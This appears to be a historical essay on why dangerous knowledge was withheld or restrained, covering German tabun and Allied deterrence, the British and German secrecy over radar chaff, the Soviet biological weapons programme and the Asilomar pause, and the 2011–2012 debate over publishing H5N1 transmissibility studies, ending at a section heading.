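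It is unclear whether Ambros thought the Allies had tabun or, if he did, why. Von Hippel suggests that he noticed American journals had stopped publishing on related chemistry. Flerov had correctly inferred a secret weapons project from a similar silence about fission, but the censors of the chemistry research were protecting work on the insecticide DDT, which Germany already knew about. Ambros did not mention the journals in his published account of the meeting.

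HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* reports that the chemist Frank Dinan instead thinks Ambros lied. Dinan searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no reference to tabun. He also argues that Ambros, as a member of IG Farben's board, must have known the patent was secret. This makes a lie plausible, but Ambros might also have misremembered a paper on a related compound.

The story depends heavily on what two participants said after the war, when both had reason to improve their reputations. Ambros was testifying at his own trial, and the court convicted him over IG Farben's use of slave labour. Speer, whom another court had convicted of war crimes, described the meeting in his memoirs. Von Hippel writes that Ambros convinced Hitler, but Ambros's published testimony does not describe Hitler's reaction. Ambros did say he had the impression that Hitler himself had not wanted to use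 gas, though according to Nuernberg Military Tribunal records he also named Joseph Goebbels, Martin Bormann and Robert Ley as supporters of gas warfare. If Hitler was already reluctant, the false claim may not have affected his decision.

### Retaliation with older gases

Suppose, using invented values, that Hitler expected to gain 10 from a surprise attack with tabun and to lose 12 when the Allies replied with mustard gas. He would hold back even if he were certain that only Germany had tabun. Now suppose he expected to lose only 6 from a reply with mustard gas, and a further 20 if the reply included nerve agents. He would then attack only if he thought there was less than a 20% chance that the Allies had nerve agents. Ambros's claim would affect his decision only in the second case.

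The Allies had large stocks of older gases. In May 1942, Winston Churchill promised that British aircraft would spread gas over military targets in Germany if the Germans used it against the Soviet Union. The American Chemical Warfare Service's budget rose from $2 million in 1940 to more than $1 billion in 1942. Tucker attributes Hitler's restraint to fear of retaliation, and OpenCourser's description of Tucker's book *War of Nerves* specifies a mistaken belief that the United States could retaliate with nerve agents. Fear of nerve agents is hard to separate from fear of the older gases, because the Allies would have used any nerve agents in addition to those gases.

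Germany was also vulnerable on the ground. Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen* cites Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, who said at Nuremberg that retaliation with gas would have crippled the army's supply system because the army relied so heavily on horses. This too is post-war testimony from a defendant, but it gives a practical reason for Germany to fear gases the Allies definitely had.

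The behaviour of Germany's allies fits the same explanation. Italy used gas against Ethiopia and Japan used it against China, but Japan avoided using it against British and American troops. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024) notes that the Axis powers knew their Western enemies had gas too.

Deterrence does not explain every case. A chapter by Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald in *The Culture of National Security* lists wars in which countries did not use gas even though they faced no threat of retaliation in kind, including the Korean War and France's wars in Indochina and Algeria. Moral revulsion and doubts about gas as a weapon may have mattered more in those wars.

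### Unready armies and the Geneva Protocol

At the start of the war, Germany could not have used its newest gases on a large scale. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, points out that many of them were not yet in a form the armed forces could deliver. Raw materials were short, and Germany was winning without gas. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* explains that gas was also poorly suited to fast attacks by tanks and infantry, because the troops would have had to advance through ground their own side had contaminated. The same article finds little evidence for the popular idea that Hitler refused to use gas because it had injured him in the First World War.

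Lack of readiness better explains why Germany did not use nerve agents in 1940 than why it did not use them in 1944. By the Normandy landings, Germany had large stocks of tabun and a crowded beachhead to attack, but it had lost control of the air, so the Allies could have retaliated against its cities. Germany had been least afraid of British and American bombers before its tabun factory was working.

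The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas and biological weapons in war. It did not ban making or storing them, and many countries reserved the right to retaliate in kind. It also had no inspectors, but a large gas attack is hard to hide, so this mattered less than it would have for a ban on stockpiles. Italy had ratified the protocol before it gassed Ethiopians. Japan and the United States had signed it but not ratified it.

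Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* compares gas with two other kinds of warfare that governments had tried to limit before the war, submarine attacks on civilian ships and the bombing of civilians. Those limits collapsed, even though Britain and Germany could each retaliate against the other's bombing. The comparison suggests that neither a written rule nor the ability to retaliate is always enough to ensure restraint. Legro's explanation, which *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* develops further, emphasises each armed force's beliefs about how to fight. Air forces had built their plans around bombing, while few senior officers wanted a gas war.

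In July 1944, Churchill considered using gas against Germany in response to its missile attacks, and dismissed moral objections as a matter of fashion. His Chiefs of Staff opposed the idea and he gave way. Germany's nerve agents might have helped it win a battle, but they could not have deterred Churchill, because he did not know Germany had them. In 1942 Germany had publicly boasted that its industry was much better equipped than Britain's for gas warfare, but it had not revealed the new weapon that might have made the threat more frightening.

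Germany's fear of the gases the Allies were known to have and its army's reluctance to fight a gas war are probably enough to explain German restraint in 1943 and 1944. The false belief about tabun may have reinforced that restraint, but nobody can say how much without better evidence of what Hitler believed.

### Why Britain and Germany both hid the foil

Radar detects an aircraft by the radio waves it reflects. Metallised strips of the right length reflect them too. *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare*, the record of a Royal Air Force history seminar, says that 2,000 strips looked like a heavy bomber on Würzburg, the radar that directed German guns and searchlights. The general name for the strips is *chaff*, but Britain called them Window and Germany called them Düppel.

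Britain and Germany developed chaff separately. *Düppel considerations* summarises a German document from about December 1943. The document lists an August 1941 warning about the danger to radar, though that date may be a misprint, and orders in October and December 1942 to develop countermeasures. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, Germany did not pursue its own version because it feared giving the British a way to counter German radar. British commanders had the same fear about the Germans.

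In April 1942 the British Chiefs of Staff agreed to let bombers drop Window. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then pointed out that it would also affect the radar carried by night fighters. If German bombers copied it, British fighters might be unable to find them, so the Chiefs of Staff withdrew permission.

By then Window was common gossip in the Royal Air Force and had inspired a cartoon in the Daily Mirror. Officials decided to spread a rumour that the trials had failed. In October 1942, British scientific intelligence reported that the Germans certainly understood the principle. Sir Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser, thought this was a decisive reason to use Window immediately, since there was no longer a secret to protect. A meeting in November postponed its use again.

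Using a secret method can teach it to an enemy, but it can also end the restraint of an enemy who already knows it, and Tizard's argument left out this second risk. The Germans might have been holding Düppel back for the same reason as the British, and a British attack using chaff would have removed that reason. An enemy who already had the method could also reply sooner than one who had to learn it first.

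### What changed the calculation

A holder in this position has to compare its gain from using the method with its loss when the enemy uses it too. In July 1943 Sir Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, estimated that Window might have saved 230 British bombers since April, and that the Germans might have saved 16 by using the same method. The figures in the first row of the table are invented, and those in the other two are based on Portal's. In all three, the enemy copies the method at once.

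| First user | Own bombers saved | Enemy bombers saved | Balance if both count equally | Balance if each enemy bomber counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either side, with equal bomber forces | 100 | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Britain, April to July 1943 | 230 | 16 | +214 | +198 |
| Germany, April to July 1943 | 16 | 230 | −214 | −444 |

A government might count each enemy bomber twice as heavily as one of its own because it cares more about protecting its own cities than about destroying the enemy's. If the two bomber forces were equal, both sides would then prefer to leave chaff unused. In 1943, Britain would have had to count each German bomber more than 14 times as heavily as one of its own to justify holding back, while Germany still had strong reason to hold back.

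If the enemy needs time to copy the method, the first user gets a head start. If the two sides have equal forces and each enemy bomber counts twice as much as one of the first user's own, going first is worthwhile only if the head start lasts more than half the period in which the method remains useful. Someone who holds a secret software flaw can face a similar choice, since using the flaw may show the victim what to repair.

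Britain's calculation had changed because its bomber force had grown while Germany's had shrunk. By June 1943, British staff had cut their estimate of the largest long-range bomber raid Germany could mount against England from 150–200 aircraft to 75–100. British losses were also rising. In March, the Air Staff estimated that Window could prevent 35% of losses to enemy action, although this assumed that it would make radar-dependent defences completely ineffective. British commanders also had evidence that an improved night-fighter radar could distinguish aircraft from foil, which made Britain less vulnerable if Germany used foil in return. Smithsonian Magazine's *Fred Whipple Figured Out How to Hide Airplanes From Enemy Radar* (2023) also links the Allies' change of mind to their growing air superiority.

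Even so, the decision took months. In April, attendees at a meeting learned that the strips in production were the wrong size and too few in number. The Chiefs of Staff then wanted to wait until after the invasion of Sicily. At a final meeting on 15 July, Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, still feared German attacks on British cities. Portal replied that the German bomber force was weak, badly trained and fully extended. Churchill took responsibility for the decision, and Bomber Command received permission to use Window from 23 July.

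Morrison's fear of retaliation was understandable after the bombing of 1940 and 1941, but it was out of date because Germany had since lost much of its ability to retaliate. The Chiefs of Staff estimated that using chaff earlier could have saved 286 aircraft and their crews, equal to a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength.

### Hamburg and the German response

On the night of 24 July 1943, Britain sent 791 bombers to Hamburg and lost 12, or 1.5%. At the 6.1% loss rate of the previous six heavy attacks on the city, Britain would have lost about 48 bombers. German searchlights swept the sky aimlessly, and ground controllers could not direct their fighters. British bombers returned in force three times over the next nine days. The raids killed tens of thousands of people and devastated the city.

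The advantage faded quickly. British losses in the four main raids rose from 1.5% to 2.2%, 3.5% and 4%. By the second raid, German controllers had stopped trying to guide fighters to individual bombers and were broadcasting the course and height of the whole formation instead. In a tactic called Wild Boar, German pilots looked for bombers by eye against the light of fires and flares over the target. On 10 August, German engineers demonstrated Würzlaus, a device to help operators of Würzburg radars distinguish moving aircraft from drifting foil. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* gives British losses of 7.6% and 6.3% in two raids on Berlin in late August and early September.

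Window remained useful. In major raids on Germany between late July and mid-November, Bomber Command lost 4.1% of its aircraft, compared with 4.7% during its earlier campaign against the Ruhr. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 105 more aircraft. The comparison is rough because the targets and tactics differed. It may also understate the benefit, since British losses had been expected to keep rising.

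Germany replied with its own strips about 11 weeks after Hamburg. According to Fandom's *Chaff (radar countermeasure)*, German bombers first dropped them on 7–8 October and used them again in raids on London in early 1944. There were too few bombers to gain much from the strips, and British fighters often found the planes anyway.

### If everyone had known

If a newspaper had explained chaff in 1942, the British and German air forces would have learned little about the method, but it would have become common knowledge that both had it. Neither could then have gained much by continuing to hide it. Engineers and fighter crews could have prepared openly, and the first attack with chaff would probably have caused less confusion. The side with more bombers would still have had the better reason to use chaff first. Publication might therefore have brought chaff into use sooner but made it less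 effective.

Timing would have mattered more for nerve agents. If Schrader's discovery had become public in 1937, the Allies would have had several years to build factories and protective equipment. Germany might then have faced a real threat of retaliation with nerve agents instead of an imagined one. The need for factories would still have limited production, so poorer countries would have learned about the weapon without being able to produce much of it.

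A release in May 1943 could have been more dangerous. Hitler might have learned that the Allies had no nerve agents and were hurrying to make them, which would have given him a reason to attack before they caught up. Fear of mustard gas might still have restrained him, but Ambros's argument would have been much weaker.

The history of older gases suggests that widespread knowledge need not lead to widespread use. Meselson (1990), in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, counted about 200 wars since 1918 and found that gas had played a part in only a few, often against victims who could not retaliate with gas. In 1945, the Soviet Union captured the main German nerve-agent plant almost intact, and the Western Allies found the research behind it. The Cold War powers built large stocks of nerve agents but did not use them on each other. In 1988, Iraq used nerve agents against Iranian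 troops and gassed Kurdish civilians at Halabja.

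## Biological weapons and genetic engineering, 1969 to 1992

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The country had been working on them since 1943, and *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the programme as having just reached fruition. The Soviet programme was so unproductive in the late 1960s that, according to one of its scientists, military commanders considered closing it. Within a few years of Nixon's announcement, the United States had destroyed its stocks, and the Soviet Union was secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

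### A cheap weapon that others could copy

The argument most closely associated with Nixon's decision came from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist. In 1963, while advising the American arms control agency, he visited the Army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick. A colonel showed him a building for making anthrax spores and explained that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. In Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson recalls realising that the low cost was a reason to stop. The United States could afford expensive weapons that most countries could not, so it had nothing to gain from inventing a cheap one.

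He developed the point for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (Meselson, 1969). He wrote that germ weapons that could threaten a large city were much simpler and cheaper to acquire than nuclear ones. American nuclear forces could already destroy whole populations, so germ weapons added nothing to deterrence. He thought many countries without nuclear weapons could develop germ weapons but none had yet done so, and he worried that American tests and production plants made others expect a germ war. The paper argued for a binding promise not to use such weapons first. That is a smaller step than closing the programme, but the same reasoning supports both.

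In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, Meselson had told senators that attacking a nuclear power with germs would be "absolutely lunatic", because people would take days to fall ill and germs do not damage missiles, so the victim could still retaliate in full. A small or poor country without nuclear weapons might see more use for germ weapons.

Suppose, using invented values, that germ weapons are worth 1 to a nuclear power, and that it loses 4 whenever another country acquires them. Twenty countries could copy its work. If continuing its weapons program makes each of them 5 percentage points more likely to acquire the weapons, one extra country does so on average, and the nuclear power ends up 3 worse off. Continuing benefits it only if each country's chance rises by less than 1.25 percentage points.

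Nobody measured the effect, but there is evidence that American work taught others. Theodor Rosebury, a scientist in the wartime American programme, published an article and a book on germ warfare soon after the war. Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that some Soviet weapons scientists later described these publications as the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that almost every direction of Soviet research after 1972 was already visible in the American programme before 1969. Meselson was therefore right about copying, but the country that copied most eagerly, the Soviet Union, was a nuclear power, which by his reasoning had little use for biological weapons. Ending the American programme also could not take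 back what Americans had already published.

### Nixon's other reasons

The surviving documents record many political considerations. In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected growing criticism of them. The Vietnam War had made the subject more sensitive, according to Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. The State Department's document summaries, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, include a complaint from the American ambassador to the United Nations that his delegation would be in difficulty without a settled policy. Nixon's science adviser urged him to publicise a renunciation widely, to overcome public cynicism about American intentions. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell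 White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved it.

Military value also mattered. Defense Secretary Laird did not much want biological weapons and favoured keeping only defensive research. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which records Nixon's decision, ordered officials to stop treating chemical and biological warfare as one category. This made it easier to give up biological weapons while keeping nerve gas. Nixon did not need the Soviet Union to give them up too, because nuclear weapons would still deter it.

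The clearest evidence of Nixon's personal reasoning comes from a later decision about toxins. These are poisons that living things make, but chemists can make some of them too, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them. In February 1970 Nixon gave them up however they were made. Kissinger later told Meselson that only one section of his paper on toxins had mattered to the President. That section was about Nixon's authority and credibility, and it drew on a newspaper editorial about how he could renounce one poison and accept another. This account is secondhand, and Meselson gave it decades later, but neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the 1969 decision in his memoirs, and no document shows that the fear of a cheap weapon persuaded Nixon. That fear probably did more to explain why the United States should want other countries to give up germ weapons too.

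### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union at first opposed separating them from chemical weapons, but changed its position in 1971. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and acquisition of biological weapons, but not research.

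The treaty has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Leitenberg writes that American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification from the British draft. This may overstate the loss, since the draft provided for investigating complaints, not for routine inspections.

Inspection would have been difficult anyway. The treaty allows countries to keep dangerous germs in types and amounts that they can justify for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. Vaccine factories and weapons factories can use much of the same equipment, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner intended. A government that considered germ weapons almost useless had little reason to insist on inspection, because it assumed a rival would gain little by cheating. That assumption was risky, since the rival's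 generals might value the weapons differently.

In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 60 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but the treaty gave them no right to visit it, and scientists abroad disagreed about the cause. In the 1980s, Meselson thought the meat explanation was plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that mapped where the victims had been and showed that the wind had carried the spores.

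### Why the Soviet Union expanded

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent years interviewing former Soviet weapons scientists for their 2012 history of the programme. The defence ministry's records remain closed, and most of the people they interviewed had never had access to high-level decisions, so their account of motives is partly inference. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971. Zilinskas puts the decision between 1969 and 1971, and refers to a further government decree in 1973, around the time the new organisation took shape. By either account, the Soviet Union had already decided to break the treaty when it signed.

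The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research and production sites. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make weapons if war approached, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year. Part of the programme operated through Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian. Its secret project, code-named Ferment, aimed to use genetic engineering to create germs that had never existed in nature, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland.

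The leading advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted chemist and one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body. He followed the open Western literature, had many contacts abroad, and knew that Soviet biology was far behind. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and the state had kept genetics out of teaching and research for decades. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov concluded that the quickest way to get money for modern biology was to present it as a weapon. He is supposed to have said, though the story may be apocryphal, that the Central Committee would refuse to pay for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon.

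The genetic engineering he was promoting did not quite exist yet. In 1972 Western scientists published the first DNA molecule joined from two different sources, and in 1973 a practical way of copying such molecules in bacteria. Aleksandr Baev, who founded the first Soviet laboratory for the genetics of microorganisms, recalled two earlier signs that Soviet biologists had noticed: a 1969 paper in *Nature* on isolating a group of bacterial genes, and news that the US Congress had set aside $10 million for genetics. A scientist who understood the field could tell from these where it was going.

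Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director who later defected, said Ovchinnikov had sent the Central Committee a memorandum modelled on an earlier appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. Pasechnik had only heard about it from friends. The evidence that Ovchinnikov was influential is stronger, since nearly all the former weapons scientists interviewed named him as the person who had won political support.

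He also needed the support of the armed forces. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, faced colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Genetic engineering gave Smirnov a reason to expand the programme. Zilinskas suggests that planners imagined using germs against American survivors of a nuclear war, or against China's much larger population. The state could run the new work through its existing weapons bureaucracy and hide it within the civilian biotechnology industry. The armed forces also tended to copy any American technology they heard about, and Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left most military decisions to them.

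### What Moscow believed about American work

Soviet distrust of Nixon's announcement gave advocates of expansion another argument. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited Fort Detrick, which the Americans were turning into a cancer laboratory. The health minister complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial. In later interviews, all the weapons scientists questioned recalled compulsory briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB told staff that the Americans were still developing germ weapons but had moved the work to universities and private companies. Touring an Army building could not disprove that claim.

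American publications helped make this believable. In 1970 a US Army journal printed an article about weapons that would affect some ethnic groups more than others. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have had official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably assumed that this one did too.

The FBI and the Army had also been feeding the Soviet Union false information about chemical and biological weapons since 1965. After November 1969 a double agent passed on messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

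It is uncertain whether the deception mattered. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that it "may have led to" a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Leitenberg later concluded from his interviews that it did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements could be true, because false reports could have affected how much anthrax the programme made without being the reason for the programme. The Central Committee papers that Leitenberg obtained do not mention the deception, but they date from 1986 onwards, so the omission is little evidence about 1971.

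Wampler suggests another source of suspicion, a Senate committee's revelation in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins despite Nixon's ban. The revelation may have confirmed Soviet fears, but it came too late to explain the original expansion.

Senior Soviet intelligence officers probably knew that the American programme had ended. If so, the claim that it continued was partly an argument that advocates of the Soviet programme used to persuade others. A more thorough inspection of Fort Detrick might have convinced some Soviet generals, but Ovchinnikov would still have wanted laboratories and Smirnov would still have wanted to keep his programme.

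### How the secret came out

The Soviet programme was secret, so it could not deter anyone, just as Germany's hidden nerve agents could not deter Churchill. Its value lay in surprise. It stayed hidden until Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

Britain and the United States first complained in private, and their leaders and officials raised the programme with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo papers show that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied it. He was also losing control of his country, and his military was lying to him. In 1992, under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the programme had existed and promised to end it.

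Yeltsin did not dismiss the officers who ran the biological weapons program. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, but talks on the details had collapsed by 1996 and the laboratories stayed closed. Western aid for converting the civilian plants to peaceful work achieved more than the agreement, because it gave foreigners access to those plants. Leitenberg found almost no sign that the weapons had spread to other countries.

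### The pause on recombinant DNA

While the Soviet government was organising its programme, Western biologists were worrying about accidents with the same technique, which joins DNA from different sources to make *recombinant DNA*. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. A colleague, Robert Pollack, objected that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

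By 1973 the method had become much easier, and scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. Berg led the resulting committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in leading journals asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would add genes for toxins or new drug resistance to bacteria that did not naturally have them. The second would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The letter also urged caution about inserting other animal DNA, but most research could continue.

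About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the restrictions. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents. The next day a large majority agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, issued similar guidelines.

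### Why the pause held

No one is known to have broken the pause. Few laboratories could then do the work, and some had to ask others for materials. Stanley Cohen, another signatory, had developed a loop of bacterial DNA that could carry foreign genes. He supplied it to colleagues on condition that they did not use it for certain risky experiments. This limited the work somewhat, but only until other laboratories made their own carriers.

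In 1974 the desire for scientific credit favoured restraint. A biologist who published a forbidden experiment would have revealed their own violation, and one who kept it secret would have earned no prize or promotion for it. In 1939, by contrast, a physicist could break the proposed secrecy pact by publishing, and would gain credit for doing so.

Suppose a biologist valued being first at 5 and counted losing the respect and funding of colleagues as a loss of 50. Breaking the pause would be worthwhile only if the chance of punishment were below 10%, and for anyone who published, it would almost certainly be higher. A government can benefit from a weapons programme without publishing. If it valued the weapon at 20 and counted exposure as a loss of 50, it would go ahead whenever it thought the chance of exposure was below 40%, and a treaty without inspectors made that easy to believe.

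Scientists also gave up little by pausing. The pause lasted about seven months, affected everyone in the field equally, and ended with a way to resume the work. A scientist who waited would probably not fall behind a rival. The people who proposed the pause could themselves have been first, so it did not look like an attempt by those who were behind to slow down the leaders. They announced it in journals that every competitor read, which gave each laboratory good reason to think the others had heard the same request.

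Researchers showed less restraint when a larger prize was available. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the material and then repeated the work with an approved carrier. The breach became public and led to questions in Congress. It was a technical violation with no known harm, but it suggests that the 1974 pause might have been harder to keep if a valuable drug had been a few months away.

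### Weapons off the agenda

The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. They wanted to settle a question about laboratory safety in a few days, and thought broader questions would make agreement impossible. The historian Susan Wright criticised this approach for turning a political problem into a technical one that biologists could solve alone.

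The omission was obvious at the time. A working group at the Asilomar conference warned that military use of genetic engineering might be the greatest danger and called for a treaty against it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers germs however they are made, came into force the following month. Nobody at Asilomar proposed a way to check whether governments were obeying such a treaty.

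A fuller discussion probably could not have stopped the Soviet programme, which the government had approved more than three years earlier. The Soviet scientists who attended the conference could not have bound the General Staff. A discussion might have led Western biologists to demand inspections or ask more questions about their Soviet colleagues' work. The narrow agenda had the practical advantage of limiting the agreement to things the participants controlled.

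### The same knowledge with different rewards

Western biologists and Soviet weapons scientists read the same papers, and both depended heavily on a few funders, so that dependence does not explain why the Western biologists showed more restraint. A funder can make restraint easier to enforce, but it can also pay everyone to abandon it. The National Institutes of Health could withhold grants from people who ignored its rules, while the Soviet state paid for biology most generously when biologists offered it weapons.

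The two groups also feared different things. Berg and his colleagues worried that their own bacteria might infect laboratory staff and the public, so even a scientist who cared only about personal safety had some reason to be careful. Soviet planners wanted to harm an enemy, and expected vaccines, distance or the choice of germ to protect their own side. They faced accidents too, but secrecy let them hide the consequences and move production elsewhere, as they did after Sverdlovsk.

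Compliance was easier to check among the biologists, although they had no inspectors either. They visited one another's laboratories, shared materials and employed one another's students, so anyone running a forbidden experiment had to hide it from people who would recognize it. In the Soviet programme, only people with a special clearance knew the purpose of the work, and they had strong reasons not to reveal it.

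The United States was under the same treaty and did not rebuild its programme, so the lack of inspection cannot be the whole explanation. American generals already had a stronger nuclear force and saw little use for germs, while Soviet generals believed they were behind and wanted an advantage that nobody expected. The United States also had a Congress and a press that could expose officials, while the Soviet Union had no independent body with the power to question its officials. The CIA still kept its forbidden stock, but the Senate committee made it public within about five years of Nixon's ban.

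## Published research on dangerous pathogens, 2011 to 2026

In 2011 two laboratories separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu experiments. Ron Fouchier led the work at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led it at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health funded both. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. A few dozen people now knew how to make a virus that might start a pandemic, and the journals had to decide whether to make that knowledge public.

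### The request to withhold details

The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to read both papers. The board could only give advice. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes five and a half weeks of deliberation, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The recommendation became public on 20 December.

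The main result, that an airborne strain could be made, was no longer secret. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier had told a flu conference that a "stupid" experiment had produced one, and had called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The board was trying to protect the method, and it later acknowledged that both teams had used well-known techniques.

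"I don't like to scare people," Paul Keim, the board's chair, said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, but the worst possibilities were "just enormous". The board mainly feared that someone would use the details to make a weapon. *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, by Butler and Ledford, reports that the board also feared an accident as more laboratories took up the work.

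The second fear is that publication will lead more laboratories to work with such a virus, making it more likely that a laboratory will let it escape by accident. If each laboratory has a 0.2% chance per year of an escape, the yearly chance of at least one escape is 0.4% with two laboratories and 7.7% with forty.

The case for publishing rested on who might help. In *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, Zimmer (2011) reports the virologist Vincent Racaniello's argument that unknown scientists who bring a fresh view to a problem often do the best experiments. Nobody could list such people in advance. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, said he recognised the board's motives but that full details of flu research were essential for public health, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

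In 2011 governments agreed on a framework under which countries share samples of flu viruses and get help with vaccines and other benefits in return. In a statement dated 30 December that year, included in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the new research could undermine that framework. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks might reasonably ask why they should send viruses to foreign laboratories that would not tell them the results.

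### The pause and the reversal

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They extended it, and it lasted a year. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that they defended the safety and importance of their work throughout. As before Asilomar, the leaders in the field paused their own work. The pause applied only to new experiments, not to the two finished papers.

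A WHO meeting in Geneva that February ended with 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signing a letter that called for full publication. The American government then asked the board to review revised versions of both papers. On 30 March the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further clarification.

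NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's and the dissenters' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near future, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also had new information suggesting that knowledge of the mutations could help health officials spot dangerous strains in birds and people. The six dissenters read Fouchier's data as showing that his virus was probably as lethal as the natural one, and they thought anyone who followed the paper could soon misuse it. They expected the benefits to be distant, because existing surveillance could not detect a fast-spreading flu in time to contain it, and close attention to laboratory mutations might distract people from the ones that mattered in nature.

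Much of this was a disagreement about what the experiment had produced. The majority said that information enabling a virus with both properties should stay out of the published paper, so it still held the principle behind its first recommendation. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why a list of approved readers proved hard

In December the board had wanted a compromise in which people with a legitimate need would still get the full details. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns says the board "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency was willing to take on the job. This is one member's account, and the official findings put more weight on the new evidence about the virus. But they also cite a "critical need" for controlled access and describe many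 of the obstacles as legal.

A useful list would have been long, because it would have had to include flu laboratories and health ministries in the countries where H5N1 was circulating, along with vaccine makers and academic virologists. If each of 1,000 readers had a 0.1% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. Cutting the list to 100 readers would reduce this to about 10% but exclude most of the people Racaniello had in mind. Someone would also have had to decide which governments to trust, and an American list of approved foreigners was likely to offend the countries whose cooperation mattered most.

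With no workable compromise, the board had to choose between publishing everything and suppressing results that health officials said they needed. It might have voted differently if a body with its own staff and rules had already existed to handle such cases.

### Rules that apply before the experiment

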